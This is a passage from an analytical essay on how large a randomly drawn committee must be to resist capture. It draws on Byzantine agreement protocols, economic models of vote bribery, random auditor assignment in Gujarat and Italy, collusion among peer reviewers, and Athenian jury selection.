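This works only if a member has no further role. If the same people voted again in the next step, the adversary could corrupt them in between. Algorand therefore draws a fresh committee for every step, and members keep no secret information except their own keys, so anyone in the pool can take over. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) calls this property "player replaceability", meaning that security doesn't depend on particular participants staying available or honest.

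The drawback is that each step needs its own draw, and each draw could produce a bad committee. Gilad and colleagues expect a decision to take 13 steps in the worst case. They choose an expected committee size of 2,000, assuming that honest users hold 80% of the money, and aim for a risk of at most five in a billion per step. By the union bound, the combined risk over 13 steps is then at most 65 in a billion.

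The committee is this large because it has to meet two conditions. A result needs more than 1,370 votes, which is 68.5% of the expected 2,000. First, there must be more than 1,370 honest members, or corrupt members could block a decision by staying silent. Second, half the honest members plus all the corrupt ones must not exceed 1,370. Otherwise, if the honest members were evenly split, the corrupt ones could vote for both sides and make both appear to win. Recalculating with Poisson distributions gives about a four in a billion chance of violating either condition, which agrees with the published figure.

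Asking each auditor to vote only once doesn't fully protect a committee from capture if an auditor could still cast a second, different vote. Suppose an auditor votes to reject a product and the manufacturer corrupts her immediately afterwards. She can't take back her vote, but she could use the same proof of membership to approve the product as well.

*Sublinear-Round Byzantine Agreement under Corrupt Majority* (Chan, Pass and Shi, 2020) prevents this by using a separate lottery for each possible vote, a technique from two earlier papers. In the auditing example, one lottery would decide who may vote to approve and another would decide who may vote to reject. An auditor who has just revealed a winning ticket for "reject" is no more likely than anyone else to hold one for "approve", so corrupting her helps the adversary no more than corrupting a random auditor. The disadvantage is that an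 honest auditor who wins only the right to approve must stay silent if the product is unsafe.

Members can also reveal themselves before they vote. If only the selected auditors download the product's test results, anyone who can see the download log can identify the panel. *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* describes a related risk in computer networks where each participant exchanges messages with only a few others. An adaptive adversary that can see who is talking to whom can corrupt all of an honest participant's contacts and cut that participant off. The paper's protocols for this case therefore assume that the adversary can't see which channels honest participants use.

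### What the adversary may see and undo

Secret selection helps only if a member's vote gets through before the adversary can interfere with it. Three of these designs make different assumptions about whether that happens.

| Design | What the adversary may see | What it may do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilad and colleagues | Messages on the network, but not honest users' secret keys | Corrupt chosen users immediately, and control the network for a limited period | Corrupt users who hold a large share of the money |
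| Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman | All messages, and the secrets of corrupted members | Corrupt members at any time, and delay messages | Delete or overtake votes already sent, or time a message using the contents of another unless that one came before it in a chain of cause and effect |
| Chan, Pass and Shi | All honest messages in the current round, before it chooses whom to corrupt | Corrupt their senders and add further messages in their names in the same round | Delete messages already sent |

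"Overtaking" means corrupting a member who has just voted and getting a false vote delivered before the real one. The survey *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) points out that an unrestricted adaptive adversary can do this. Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman assume that the adversary can't, and mention that this can be enforced by having members use a separate key for each message and delete each key immediately after use. Someone who corrupts a member after that has no key to send a replacement vote with.

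If the adversary can delete votes that members have already sent, small committees lose their advantage. The survey reports a proof that the number of messages any randomised agreement protocol needs then grows with the square of the number of participants. For 10,000 participants, that is on the order of 100 million messages, about as many as if everyone wrote to everyone else.

The adversary's speed matters for the same reason. *SoK* (2023), a survey of ways to scale up blockchains, describes Algorand's approach as safe if corruption takes some time. Gilad and colleagues claim that Algorand can withstand even an adversary that corrupts chosen users immediately, but they acknowledge an exception for users who propose blocks. A block is too large to send in a single packet, so a very fast attacker could notice the first packets and disconnect the sender before the rest go out. Algorand can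 keep making progress only if such an attack takes longer than the few seconds needed to send a block.

### An adversary that sees everything

Dufoulon and Pandurangan study a much stronger adversary. It has unlimited computing power, so cryptography can't hide anything from it, and it sees every participant's random choices in the current round before deciding whom to corrupt. It can then replace the corrupted participants' messages before anyone receives them. A secret lottery is useless against this adversary, which sees who was drawn before they can vote.

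Their protocol still lets all the honest participants agree on an answer if fewer than a third of the pool is corrupt. It uses groups of participants to generate shared coin tosses. Each member of a group picks +1 or −1 at random and announces it, and the sign of the total determines the result of the toss.

If 10,000 people take part in one toss, the total typically differs from zero by about 100. An adversary that changes 50 people's +1 to −1 lowers the total by 100, so roughly 30% of the time the total is too far from zero for the adversary to change its sign. This is enough for the protocol, which can keep tossing until a coin works. Dufoulon and Pandurangan prove that such a coin works with up to ½√N corrupt participants, or 50 in a pool of 10,000.

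If t of the N participants in the pool are corrupt, this security needs a number of rounds at most proportional to t² log N / N, or to t / log N if that is smaller. Efron (2026) proves in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as t² / (N log N), so no protocol can do much better. If a fixed share of the pool is corrupt, this lower bound is almost proportional to N. Against a static adversary that also sees everything, the number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of N.

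Efron's proof also shows why a larger committee gives little protection if the members run the lottery themselves and this adversary is watching. In a pool of N participants, the adversary can guarantee an outcome that would normally have probability p by corrupting about √(N × ln(1/p)) of them on average, up to a constant factor. For a pool of 10,000, this expression is about 370 for a one-in-a-million outcome and 530 for a one-in-a-trillion outcome. Making capture a million times less likely in a fair draw therefore increases the expression by only about 40%.

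These results are a warning about relying on secrecy, but they don't rule out ordinary random committees. The adversary in these proofs can see everyone's private coin tosses as they happen and act before any message arrives. Efron also mentions a "late adversary", which sees everything after a delay of some number of rounds. This model is more realistic for an organiser who can keep the selection secret until the vote.

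### Extra members in case some are silenced

An adversary that can't corrupt a member may still be able to silence them, for example by flooding their computer with traffic. The organiser can compensate by drawing extra members, provided the adversary can silence only a limited number.

When a majority of the votes cast decides the outcome, silencing honest members has the same effect as their absence. If the adversary can silence s of them after the draw, the margin falls by s/(2n). With a 30% corrupt share and a risk target of one in a million, silencing 20 members raises the Hoeffding size from 173 to 264, so drawing 20 replacements isn't enough.

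If a decision needs a majority of all seats, the danger is instead that the adversary blocks it. Each silenced member reduces the margin against blocking by 1/n, and the committee needs 344 members to keep this risk below one in a million.

If the adversary can silence a fixed fraction of any committee, it can silence more members of a larger one. With a 30% corrupt share and an adversary that can silence 40% of the seats, no committee size is enough, because half of the remaining votes are corrupt on average.

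### Short terms and gradual corruption

A panel that spends weeks examining a product can't disband after a single vote. The organiser can instead limit how long members serve, assuming that corrupting them takes longer. In the extreme case, the organiser draws the panel on the day it decides. According to *SoK*, the blockchain RapidChain assumes that an adversary can corrupt computers only at the start and between fixed periods called epochs. Gilad and colleagues describe two other systems that assume the adversary can't corrupt the selected members, or most of them, within a period such as a day.

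If corruption is gradual, an organiser can calculate how much a long term costs. Suppose each honest person has the same small chance of being corrupted in any short period, at a rate of λ per week. The chance of staying honest for T weeks is e^(−λT), and the corrupt share becomes

β + (1 − β)(1 − e^(−λT))

The table starts with a corrupt share of 20% and a rate of 1% a week. It gives the Hoeffding size for a majority vote and a risk target of one in a million.

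| Weeks | Corrupt share | Committee size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 77 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 138 |
| 20 | 34.5% | 288 |
| 30 | 40.7% | 805 |
| 40 | 46.4% | 5,256 |

The required committee size nearly doubles over ten weeks. After 47 weeks, half the members are corrupt on average, so no committee is large enough. At a corruption rate of 10% a week, this happens in less than five weeks.

Whether shorter terms help depends on whom the adversary is corrupting. If it is gradually corrupting the whole pool, new members are as likely to be corrupt as the old ones. T then runs from when the organiser last vetted the pool, and only new vetting or honest recruits can lower the corrupt share.

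If the adversary targets serving members and leaves the rest of the pool alone, T is measured from the draw. Replacing the committee every week for ten weeks means ten draws, so each needs a risk target of one in ten million to keep the overall risk at one in a million. Each weekly committee still needs only 95 members, compared with 138 for a single committee that serves all ten weeks. But the organiser has to fill 950 seats instead of 138, and each new committee has to learn the case from the beginning.

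The formula assumes that members are corrupted independently at a constant rate, so a larger committee loses more members each week. If the adversary can instead corrupt only a fixed number of people a week, a larger committee takes longer to capture. At two a week, the adversary would need about 16 weeks to corrupt the 32 further members required for a majority on the committee of 159.

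## Does a larger committee cost more to bribe?

An adversary who learns the names on a committee of 159 may need only 32 more members, but must still pay them. If every vote has a price, bribing a large enough committee costs more than the decision is worth. Economists disagree about whether the price of a vote stays the same as a committee grows.

### A fixed price per vote

Suppose approval of the unsafe product is worth $1 million to the manufacturer, and every auditor who isn't already corrupt will sell a vote for $50,000. A quarter of the panel is corrupt on average and a majority decides, so the manufacturer has to buy about another quarter of the seats. With a prize v and a price p, the bill is (θ − β)n × p, and bribery stops paying when

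n ≥ v / ((θ − β)p)

For the panel of 15, the bill averages about $212,500, so bribery is very profitable. It stops paying on average at 80 members.

This size grows in proportion to the prize, so a product worth $2 million needs 160 auditors. The margin matters less than in Hoeffding's formula, since halving it doubles the committee instead of quadrupling it.

### Adding members who know nothing new

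Name-Correa and Yildirim derive the price of a vote from what the members want. Their game has an organiser, an applicant and a pool of experts:

1. The applicant submits a project. Its value to society, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −S and S.
2. The organiser chooses the committee's size and voting rule.
3. The members learn s at no cost.
4. The applicant, who doesn't know s, offers each member a bribe b, payable if the committee accepts the project.
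5. The members vote. A member with corruptibility α votes to accept if s + αb is above zero. Each member's α is private, and its average is μ.

With a single expert and no bribe, the project passes half the time. Each dollar offered raises that chance by μ/(2S), which is worth μv/(2S) to the applicant. That dollar costs the applicant 50 cents on average, because the applicant pays only if the project passes. Bribery is therefore unprofitable if μv/S is at most 1.

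If it is profitable, the organiser adds members and requires unanimity. The applicant now has to pay n bribes, and they work only if they persuade the least corruptible member. Let μₙ be that member's expected corruptibility. The applicant offers nothing if

μₙ/n ≤ S/v

Extra members increase the number of bribes needed and make it more likely that at least one member is hard to bribe, even though they add no information.

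In an example from Name-Correa and Yildirim, μv/S = 25. If all experts were equally corruptible, deterring bribery would take 25 members. If corruptibility follows an exponential distribution, in which most people are hard to bribe and a few are very easy, μₙ is μ/n and five members are enough.

The committee must grow if the applicant has more to gain relative to the project's social value, if experts become more corruptible, or if several applicants compete for one approval. With equally corruptible experts, the 25-member committee must grow to 34 members for two applicants and 126 for ten.

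Threats are harder to deter than bribes, because an applicant whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. If the applicant can credibly threaten to spend as much as the prize is worth on inflicting harm, the exponential example needs eight members instead of five. Making members justify their votes reduces the number needed. If defending a harmful project is three times as bad for a member as the project's harm, three members are enough.

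Unanimity still leaves a rival manufacturer needing only one vote for a rejection.

### Hiding the members

If the organiser appoints one expert and keeps the name secret, the applicant has to spread its bribes over the pool of N experts. Only 1/N of the money reaches the appointed expert, so bribery is unprofitable when μ/N is at most S/v. If the experts are equally corruptible, the same condition applies to a public committee containing the whole pool. In the exponential example, one anonymous expert from a pool of 25 deters bribery as well as five named experts.

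In smaller pools, hiding the committee's size as well as its members' names can backfire. Once nobody offers bribes, the organiser is tempted to save money by appointing fewer members, and the applicant anticipates this. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that some bribery therefore persists in pools of nine to 24. Announcing the size but not the names solves the problem, with three members for pools of up to 12 and two for larger pools.

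These results assume that the applicant pays every expert it has bribed, including those who weren't on the committee, since none of them would admit that they weren't. This assumption fails if members can prove that they had a seat, as they can with the verifiable random functions described in the previous section.

Secrecy raises the cost of bribery only if panel members can't prove afterwards that they served. With the certification body's panel of 15 kept secret, the manufacturer needs 100 more corrupt auditors to have an even chance of a majority. Paying each of them $50,000 in advance would cost $5 million, for a half chance of winning $1 million. But if it promises $50,000 only to those who later prove that they sat on the panel and voted for approval, it expects to pay fewer than four of the 100, or at most $187,500. The promises raise its chance of success from 1.5% to 50%, an increase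 worth about $485,000.

### Winning every vote for almost nothing

A larger committee costs more to bribe in both models so far, but *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004; journal version 2007) shows that this can be entirely wrong.

Suppose five honest auditors decide by majority whether to approve an unsafe product. Each would lose $100,000 if the panel approved it, perhaps through damage to her reputation. The manufacturer offers each auditor $1 for a vote to approve, plus $100,000 if that vote is decisive, meaning that exactly two of the other four auditors also approve.

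| Approvals among the other four | Her result if she rejects | Her result if she approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | $1 |
| 2 | $0 | −$100,000 + $100,001 = $1 |
| 3 or 4 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 + $1 = −$99,999 |

Each auditor is $1 better off approving, whatever the others do, so all five approve. No vote is then decisive, so the manufacturer pays $5 in total and each auditor loses $99,999. Bribing a single auditor who decided alone would have cost just over $100,000, so the committee is far cheaper to corrupt.

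A larger panel doesn't help, because the manufacturer could win every vote on a panel of 101 for $101. Letting the auditors talk to each other first doesn't help either, since each of them still gains by breaking any promise to reject. The manufacturer needs only four of the five auditors, because any one of those four could change her vote without affecting the result.

The scheme depends on several assumptions:

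- **The votes are observable.** The manufacturer must know how each auditor voted and whether her vote was decisive.
- **The promise is credible.** If exactly three auditors approved, all three votes would be decisive and the manufacturer would owe $300,003. It never expects to pay this, but the auditors must believe that it could and would. For a panel of 101, the sum is about $5.1 million, so a larger panel can still deter a poor or untrustworthy briber.
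- **The rule is not unanimity.** If approval took all five votes, every vote to approve would be decisive, and the manufacturer would have to pay more than $500,000.
- **The auditors can't make binding agreements.** If they could, they might agree in advance to fine anyone who voted to approve.
- **They care only about the outcome.** An auditor must not mind voting for an unsafe product that will be approved anyway.

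The last assumption explains the conflict with the fixed-price model. Suppose an auditor would need $60,000 to vote for an unsafe product, regardless of the outcome, because of her conscience or because her employer would punish her. The manufacturer must then pay four auditors $60,000 each, or $240,000. (For larger committees, Dal Bó has the briber compensate every member in this way, but paying one more than a majority is enough.) With 15 auditors, the manufacturer must pay nine of them, or $540,000. A vote therefore has a fixed price to the extent that members care about how they themselves vote, while the payment needed to overcome their concern about the outcome can fall to zero.

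### Secret ballots and published counts

If the ballot is secret and the manufacturer sees only whether the panel approved the product, it can promise money for approval but not for decisive votes. An auditor whose vote is decisive then compares the payment with her $100,000 loss, so the manufacturer has to offer slightly more than $100,000 to each of three of the five auditors. The total cost rises from $5 to about $300,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of votes needed.

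Votes are hard to keep secret on a small panel. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) points out that political operatives can infer how individuals voted if the voting unit is small enough. When a panel's vote is announced as 5–0, everyone knows how each auditor voted. A 3–2 approval doesn't reveal individual votes, but any auditor who can prove that she voted to approve can also prove that her vote was decisive. Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, find that voting bodies are at particular risk when bribers can base payments on both individual votes and vote shares.

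The body should therefore announce only the decision. It must also prevent auditors from proving how they voted, for example with a photograph of the ballot, because a briber with enough of these proofs can count the votes.

Hiding the count is not enough if individual votes remain visible. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) study a briber who can base a member's payment only on that member's own vote, whether or not it is decisive. Only the member knows how much they would lose from a wrong decision, and the loss is equally likely to be anything between zero and one unit.

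With three members, bribing all of them costs less than paying two of them one unit each, for a total of 2. Suppose members sell their votes if their loss is below a cut-off x, so each sells with probability x. A member is decisive if exactly one of the other two sells, which has probability 2x(1 − x). For a member at the cut-off, the expected loss from selling is x times this probability, which peaks at 8/27 when x = 2/3. If the briber offers each member slightly more than 8/27, a member at any cut-off below one unit gains by selling, so no such cut-off can last and everyone sells. The total cost is just over 8/9, less than half the cost of buying two votes outright.

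Their formulas give these costs for larger committees. In the last column, members vote one after another and can see the earlier votes.

| Members | Votes needed | Payment on outcome only | Payment for votes, cast together | Payment for votes, cast in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| 101 | 51 | 51 | 4.04 | 1.98 |

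When members vote openly and at the same time, the cost of bribing them grows only with about the square root of the committee's size. When they vote in turn under majority rule, the cost never reaches 2 units, because early voters sell their votes and rely on later ones to stop the project. If the project needs unanimous approval, the cost is again one unit per member, or 101 units for the largest committee.

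Some bribers seem to have understood this. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* applies the three-member example to the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

The cost also depends on the order of the offers. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zapal model a leader who approaches committee members one at a time. When the leader promises to pay only if the policy passes, each vote costs almost nothing. Members in the model commit their votes in exchange for that promise, so a leader facing a secret ballot would need another way to hold them to the deal.

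Secret ballots also have a cost, because nobody can punish an individual auditor for a bad vote. Suppose each auditor who voted for an unsafe product would lose a contract worth $60,000. With open voting, the manufacturer has to pay four auditors $60,000 each, as before. With a secret ballot, there are two possibilities:

- The body dismisses the whole panel after a bad approval. The loss of the contract then depends on the outcome, like the damage to an auditor's reputation, and three auditors cost $160,000 each, or $480,000.
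- The body dismisses nobody. Three auditors then cost $100,000 each, or $300,000. Open voting would be more expensive to corrupt only if the contract were worth more than $75,000.

Dal Bó finds that open voting never makes capture by a single briber more expensive. But it lets the public remove corrupt members one by one, so he recommends it where individual accountability is strong and the public can recognise a bad vote.

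Morgan and Várdy find that a larger voting body is harder to buy when there is only one interest group, but may be easier to buy when groups compete. In their model, the secret ballot is effective against competing groups but much less so against a single one.

### Rewards for reporting offers

Payments for decisive votes work because no auditor can stop the approval alone. A reporting rule can give each auditor that power. Suppose that whenever an auditor proves that someone offered her a bribe, the body cancels the vote, draws a new panel, and pays her a $50,000 reward.

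Under the manufacturer's original offer, an auditor who keeps quiet gets $1 and loses $100,000 when the product is approved. If she reports the offer, she avoids the loss, at least with this panel, and collects the reward. To keep her quiet, the manufacturer must offer more than $150,000. It needs at least three auditors, so the price of the panel rises from $5 to more than $450,000. A panel of 15 would require bribing eight auditors for a total of more than $1.2 million, which exceeds the manufacturer's prize.

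Even without a reward, the right to cancel the vote would raise the price to $100,000 per auditor. Dal Bó examines a related remedy, in which the members hear the offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity. If any one member can impose unanimity, capturing the panel of five costs $500,000. If all five must agree to the change, the manufacturer can block it by bribing only one member, and the cost falls to $100,000.

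Larger panels also make it more likely that an auditor will report a bribe offer. Suppose each auditor who receives an offer reports it with probability 5%, independently of the others. To ensure that no single vote is decisive, the manufacturer has to approach at least four auditors on a panel of five, nine on a panel of 15 and 52 on a panel of 101. The chance that at least one of them reports an offer is then 19%, 37% and 93% respectively.

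This defence requires proof, but a careful briber makes its offers in person and leaves no record. A reward also tempts people to fabricate evidence, and a rival manufacturer could use false reports to delay an approval repeatedly. If auditors fear retaliation, the reward has to compensate them for that as well.

### Less reason to study the case

An auditor whose vote hardly matters also has little reason to study the product. Suppose a correct decision is worth $10,000 to her. If she studies the test results, she votes correctly 70% of the time, and otherwise she has to guess. Studying improves the decision only when the other votes are evenly split, so its value to her is the chance of a split × 0.2 × $10,000. If all the others study, the values are:

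| Committee size | Chance that her vote is decisive | Value of studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $2,000 |
| 5 | 26% | $529 |
| 15 | 6.2% | $124 |
| 101 | 0.0013% | 3 cents |

On a panel of 101, reading even a single page would take a member more time than it is worth to her. But if everyone else guessed, her vote would be decisive 8% of the time and studying would be worth $159 to her, so a few members might still study.

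Name-Correa and Yildirim include this problem in an extension of their model, where members must pay to learn the project's value and decide in a random order whether to do so. A lone expert pays if the cost is below S/4, the average benefit of accepting only good projects. In a larger committee, only the last member in the order studies the project, because the others leave the work to that member. The others vote to accept, so under unanimity the informed member's vote decides.

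The uninformed members serve as decoys, because the applicant doesn't know who has studied the project and has to bribe everyone. If bribery weren't possible, the organiser would have no reason to appoint them, a conclusion Name-Correa and Yildirim also draw from Nicola Persico's 2004 model of committees. In the exponential example, the committee needed to deter bribery grows from five members to 25. A large committee no longer benefits from the chance that one member is especially hard to bribe, because only the informed member's honesty matters.

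The decoys are safe only under unanimity. Under majority rule, 24 automatic votes to accept would approve everything.

If members make less effort on a large committee, they make more honest mistakes, which can also undermine the statistical case for enlarging it. If 10% of the pool is corrupt and the committee becomes so large that honest members guess, 55% of votes are wrong on average, and a majority is more likely to be wrong than right. An organiser who enlarges a committee should therefore give members a reason to study that doesn't depend on their vote being decisive, such as requiring a written report.

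### Which size governs

The statistical size limits the chance that a random draw gives the adversary a majority, and the bribery-proof size makes it unprofitable to buy the votes the adversary still needs. If the adversary can't identify members before they vote, and members can't prove afterwards that they served, the statistical size is enough. If the names are public but nobody in the pool is already corrupt, only the bribery-proof size matters.

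If the pool contains corrupt members and the names are public, the larger of the two sizes is not enough. The fixed-price formula assumes an average draw, but the adversary can see the actual panel and wait for one with unusually many corrupt members.

Let k = v/p be the number of votes that the prize can pay for. The organiser wants the corrupt members to fall at least k votes short of the threshold, which reduces the margin from ε to ε − k/n. If A is the Hoeffding size and B = k/ε is the fixed-price size, both before rounding, putting the smaller margin into Hoeffding's formula gives

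n ≥ (√A + √(A + 4B))² / 4

The result is always at least A + B. For a pool that is 30% corrupt, a majority vote and a risk target of one in a million, the sizes are:

| Votes the prize can pay for | Statistical size | Bribery-proof size | Size for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 173 | 25 | 220 |
| 32 | 173 | 160 | 434 |
| 100 | 173 | 500 | 893 |

The statistical size is larger until the prize is enough to buy about 35 votes. Beyond that, the fixed-price size is larger, and it grows in proportion to the prize.

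None of these sizes helps if the adversary can pay for decisive votes and members care only about the outcome. The organiser then has to change the voting rule, hide the votes or encourage members to report offers.

At the certification body, the manufacturer can buy 20 votes with its $1 million. With a risk target of 1%, Serfling's formula for small pools gives a panel of 138, so every product would need more than a third of all the auditors. If the body can keep both the panel members' names and their votes secret, a panel of about 15 is enough.

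## How well does the model fit human reviewers?

A panel of about 15 is enough only if the certification body knows roughly what share of its pool is corrupt, draws from the pool uniformly, and can keep the members secret until they vote. Whether one auditor is corrupt must also not depend on whether another is, and any auditor must be able to replace any other. People fit some of these assumptions worse than computers do.

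Organisers usually know who is in the pool, because certification bodies keep registers and conferences keep lists of reviewers. The corrupt share is much harder to find out. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), which looks for rings of reviewers who favour each other, had to plant artificial collusion in its data because there are no labelled examples of real collusion. Its method also needs an honest majority, since a ring that dominates the pool determines what looks normal. Organisers most need to know whether the majority is corrupt, and the method can't rule that out.

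*Looking for Bidding Teammates* tested several detectors on simulated colluders who hid their dishonest bids among genuine ones. The best achieved an F1 score of 0.322. F1 combines the share of colluders a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, so a detector with 32% on both would get about this score. If vetting finds only 32% of corrupt members, 60 clean results leave a one-in-a-million upper limit of 64% on the corrupt share. Because that limit is above half, no committee size makes a majority vote safe.

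### Corruption that comes with the job

An organiser can also check auditors' work instead of their honesty. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly emissions audit, and they normally choose and pay their own auditors. The factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the estimated cost of a proper audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

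The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For 233 of them, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factories.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

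Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

We can't tell how much of this came from random assignment, because every factory in the treatment group got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat readings. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

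Each factory had only one auditor, so the experiment doesn't test committees either. But it does show a problem with treating the corrupt share as a fixed property of the pool. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The difference in reporting persisted when the researchers compared the same auditors' work in the two groups, so the same firm could be more lenient when the factory was its client.

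Static capture of human reviewers often involves no bribe. Auditors may already have a reason to favor the company they audit, because they hope to be hired again or because their employer or funder depends on it. These incentives affect many auditors at once, so they act as a common cause, and a larger panel from the same market gives little protection. Changing who appoints and pays the auditors can lower β for all of them.

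### Random auditors in Italy

An Italian reform gives better evidence on appointment rules. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. From 2012, each town switched to randomly drawn auditors when its existing auditors' terms ended. Mayors didn't control the timing, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had already switched with towns that hadn't.

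| Auditors who | Before the reform | After |
|---|---|---|
| lived in the town they audited | 31% | under 1% |
| were serving a second term | 57% | 1% |
| shared a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%. They did this without cutting spending, mostly by collecting over 20% more property tax. These figures measure the towns' finances, so they are only indirect evidence that the auditors became more independent.

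Besides introducing the draw, the reform practically ended reappointment, set minimum experience requirements, and brought almost 14,000 new auditors into the pool. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the draw picked one of these newcomers. But towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants could get auditors only from the old pool, and their finances still improved considerably. Vannutelli also finds suggestive evidence that the effect was larger where the last auditor the mayor chose was in a first term and could still hope for a second.

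In December 2019, large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee. If the head can sway the other members, drawing the remaining seats at random protects the committee much less from capture.

### Who is left in the draw

Human reviewers can refuse a seat on a committee, whereas a computer that is selected normally serves. Refusals skew the draw just as absences skew a vote. If 40% of the certification body's honest auditors decline to serve and all the corrupt ones accept, the corrupt share of those willing to serve rises from 25% to 36%, and the chance of capturing a panel of 15 rises from 1.5% to 12%.

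Refusals can also help the organiser. The auditors in Gujarat volunteered for the scheme, and the prospect of repeat readings may have put off the least honest firms. The better pay attracted more volunteers than the scheme needed, so the organisers could still use a lottery. An organiser who expects refusals can make service compulsory, or pay enough that honest people accept.

Recusal, in which members with a conflict of interest step aside, lowers the corrupt share if the organiser can check for conflicts, for instance in a register of past clients. If members have to declare their own conflicts, honest auditors will step aside over minor connections while corrupt ones stay silent.

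Expertise requirements can do more damage. Suppose the product is a new type of battery that only 40 of the 400 auditors understand, and 20 of these 40 are corrupt because they have worked mainly for the manufacturer. The corrupt share of the register is still 25%, but a panel of 15 drawn from the specialists has a 50% chance of capture, so the body should estimate β separately for each specialism. It can't simply drop the requirement, because experts also find more. Vannutelli reports that the effects of random assignment increased with the auditors' expertise.

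The audited party may also have the right to challenge individual members. Suppose the body draws 20 names and the manufacturer may strike out five. The manufacturer knows which auditors are corrupt, so it removes five honest ones. It now needs eight corrupt auditors among the 20 names, and its chance of capturing the panel is 9.6%. The body could require a reason for each challenge and have someone with no stake in the case decide whether to allow it.

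### Deals between reviewers

Peer review combines the problems of expertise and self-selection, because conferences want specialists and ask them which papers they want to review. Jecmen and colleagues simulated a dishonest reviewer who bids only on one target paper, using data from a conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A reviewer ranked eighth for fit with the paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee it with the right bids. A reviewer ranked 100th got the paper more than a quarter of the time.

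Their remedy is the partly random assignment described earlier. An optimisation program finds the probabilities that give the best overall fit within the organisers' limits, and a lottery then draws an assignment using those probabilities. With a limit of 50%, the dishonest reviewer succeeded at most about half the time.

That limit applies to each reviewer separately. In the worst case, two colluders could still be assigned the same paper half the time and outvote the third reviewer. Jecmen and colleagues therefore add an option to avoid assigning reviewers from the same institution to the same paper. In a test with randomly formed groups of 15, this did not reduce fit. Even when they divided nearly all the reviewers into three groups of 811, the assignment kept 99.1% of the fit it would otherwise have had.

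Colluders no longer need to share an institution. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* describes reviewers who advertise for partners on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. Two strangers agree to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Because they have never worked together, conflict-of-interest checks don't flag them.

According to the paper's model, such a deal should collapse if it happens only once. Once a reviewer is assigned a partner's paper, writing a dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment but doesn't affect the review the partner writes in return. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has a reason to start. The deals survive because authors see their own reviews, conferences recur every few months, and the group remembers who kept their word.

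Random assignment makes it harder for an author to tell whether a partner broke their deal. Under the usual assignment, the reviewer ranked eighth would certainly have got the paper by bidding, so a partner in that position who doesn't get it must have broken the deal. With a 50% limit, a partner who bids still misses the paper at least half the time. If the author initially thought the partner was as likely to break the deal as to bid, missing the paper raises the probability that the partner broke it to at most 67%. The author can't fairly punish the partner on that evidence, and a partner who knows this has less reason to bid.

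*CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusive bidding, also recommends some randomness in assigning papers to reviewers. Its colluders have similar expertise and could plausibly want to review each other's papers for honest reasons, so their bids alone don't prove collusion.

None of this stops reviewers from making a deal after they are assigned, a case Jecmen and colleagues leave for future work. It is also unclear how much collusion random assignment prevents at real conferences, since nobody knows which reviewers were colluding.

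### Approaches take time

In the blockchain models, an adversary may be able to corrupt 32 chosen members at once. To corrupt human reviewers, it has to find out what each one wants or fears, contact them, and wait for an answer, and anyone it approaches can report the attempt.

In the stranger's deal, one reviewer has to go first and reveal which paper is theirs, which gives a stranger proof of who they are and what they intend. If being reported would hurt that reviewer nine times as much as a successful deal would help, revealing the paper makes sense only if the stranger is at least 90% likely to be a genuine partner.

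If corrupting reviewers takes time, that helps the organiser only when the panel finishes quickly, and many audits are slow. Gujarat's auditors visit each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, and Italy's auditors serve three-year terms, during which they also advise on the budget. These auditors can't be anonymous because they meet the people they audit, and they are hard to replace partway through.

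### Athenian juries

The courts of ancient Athens solved this by choosing the jurors, hearing the case and voting in a single day. Each year the city drew up a list of 6,000 jurors. By the fourth century BC, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, attributed to Aristotle or his school, officials held a lottery on the morning of the trial among the jurors who turned up, and another to decide which court each would sit in. A private case had 201 or 401 jurors, and a public one usually had 501 or more. The jurors heard both sides and voted by secret ballot.

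A defendant who knew the 501 jurors in advance would need to bribe 251 of them to have a majority. If a lottery chose the jurors that morning from a list of 6,000, he would need to bribe 3,000 people on the list for an even chance of a majority. If he had bribed 40% of the list and everyone turned up, his chance would be about one in a million.

The weak point was attendance. Suppose a defendant had 1,000 supporters among the 6,000 jurors on the list. If all of them turned up one morning but only 1,000 other jurors did, half the pool for the draw would be on his side.

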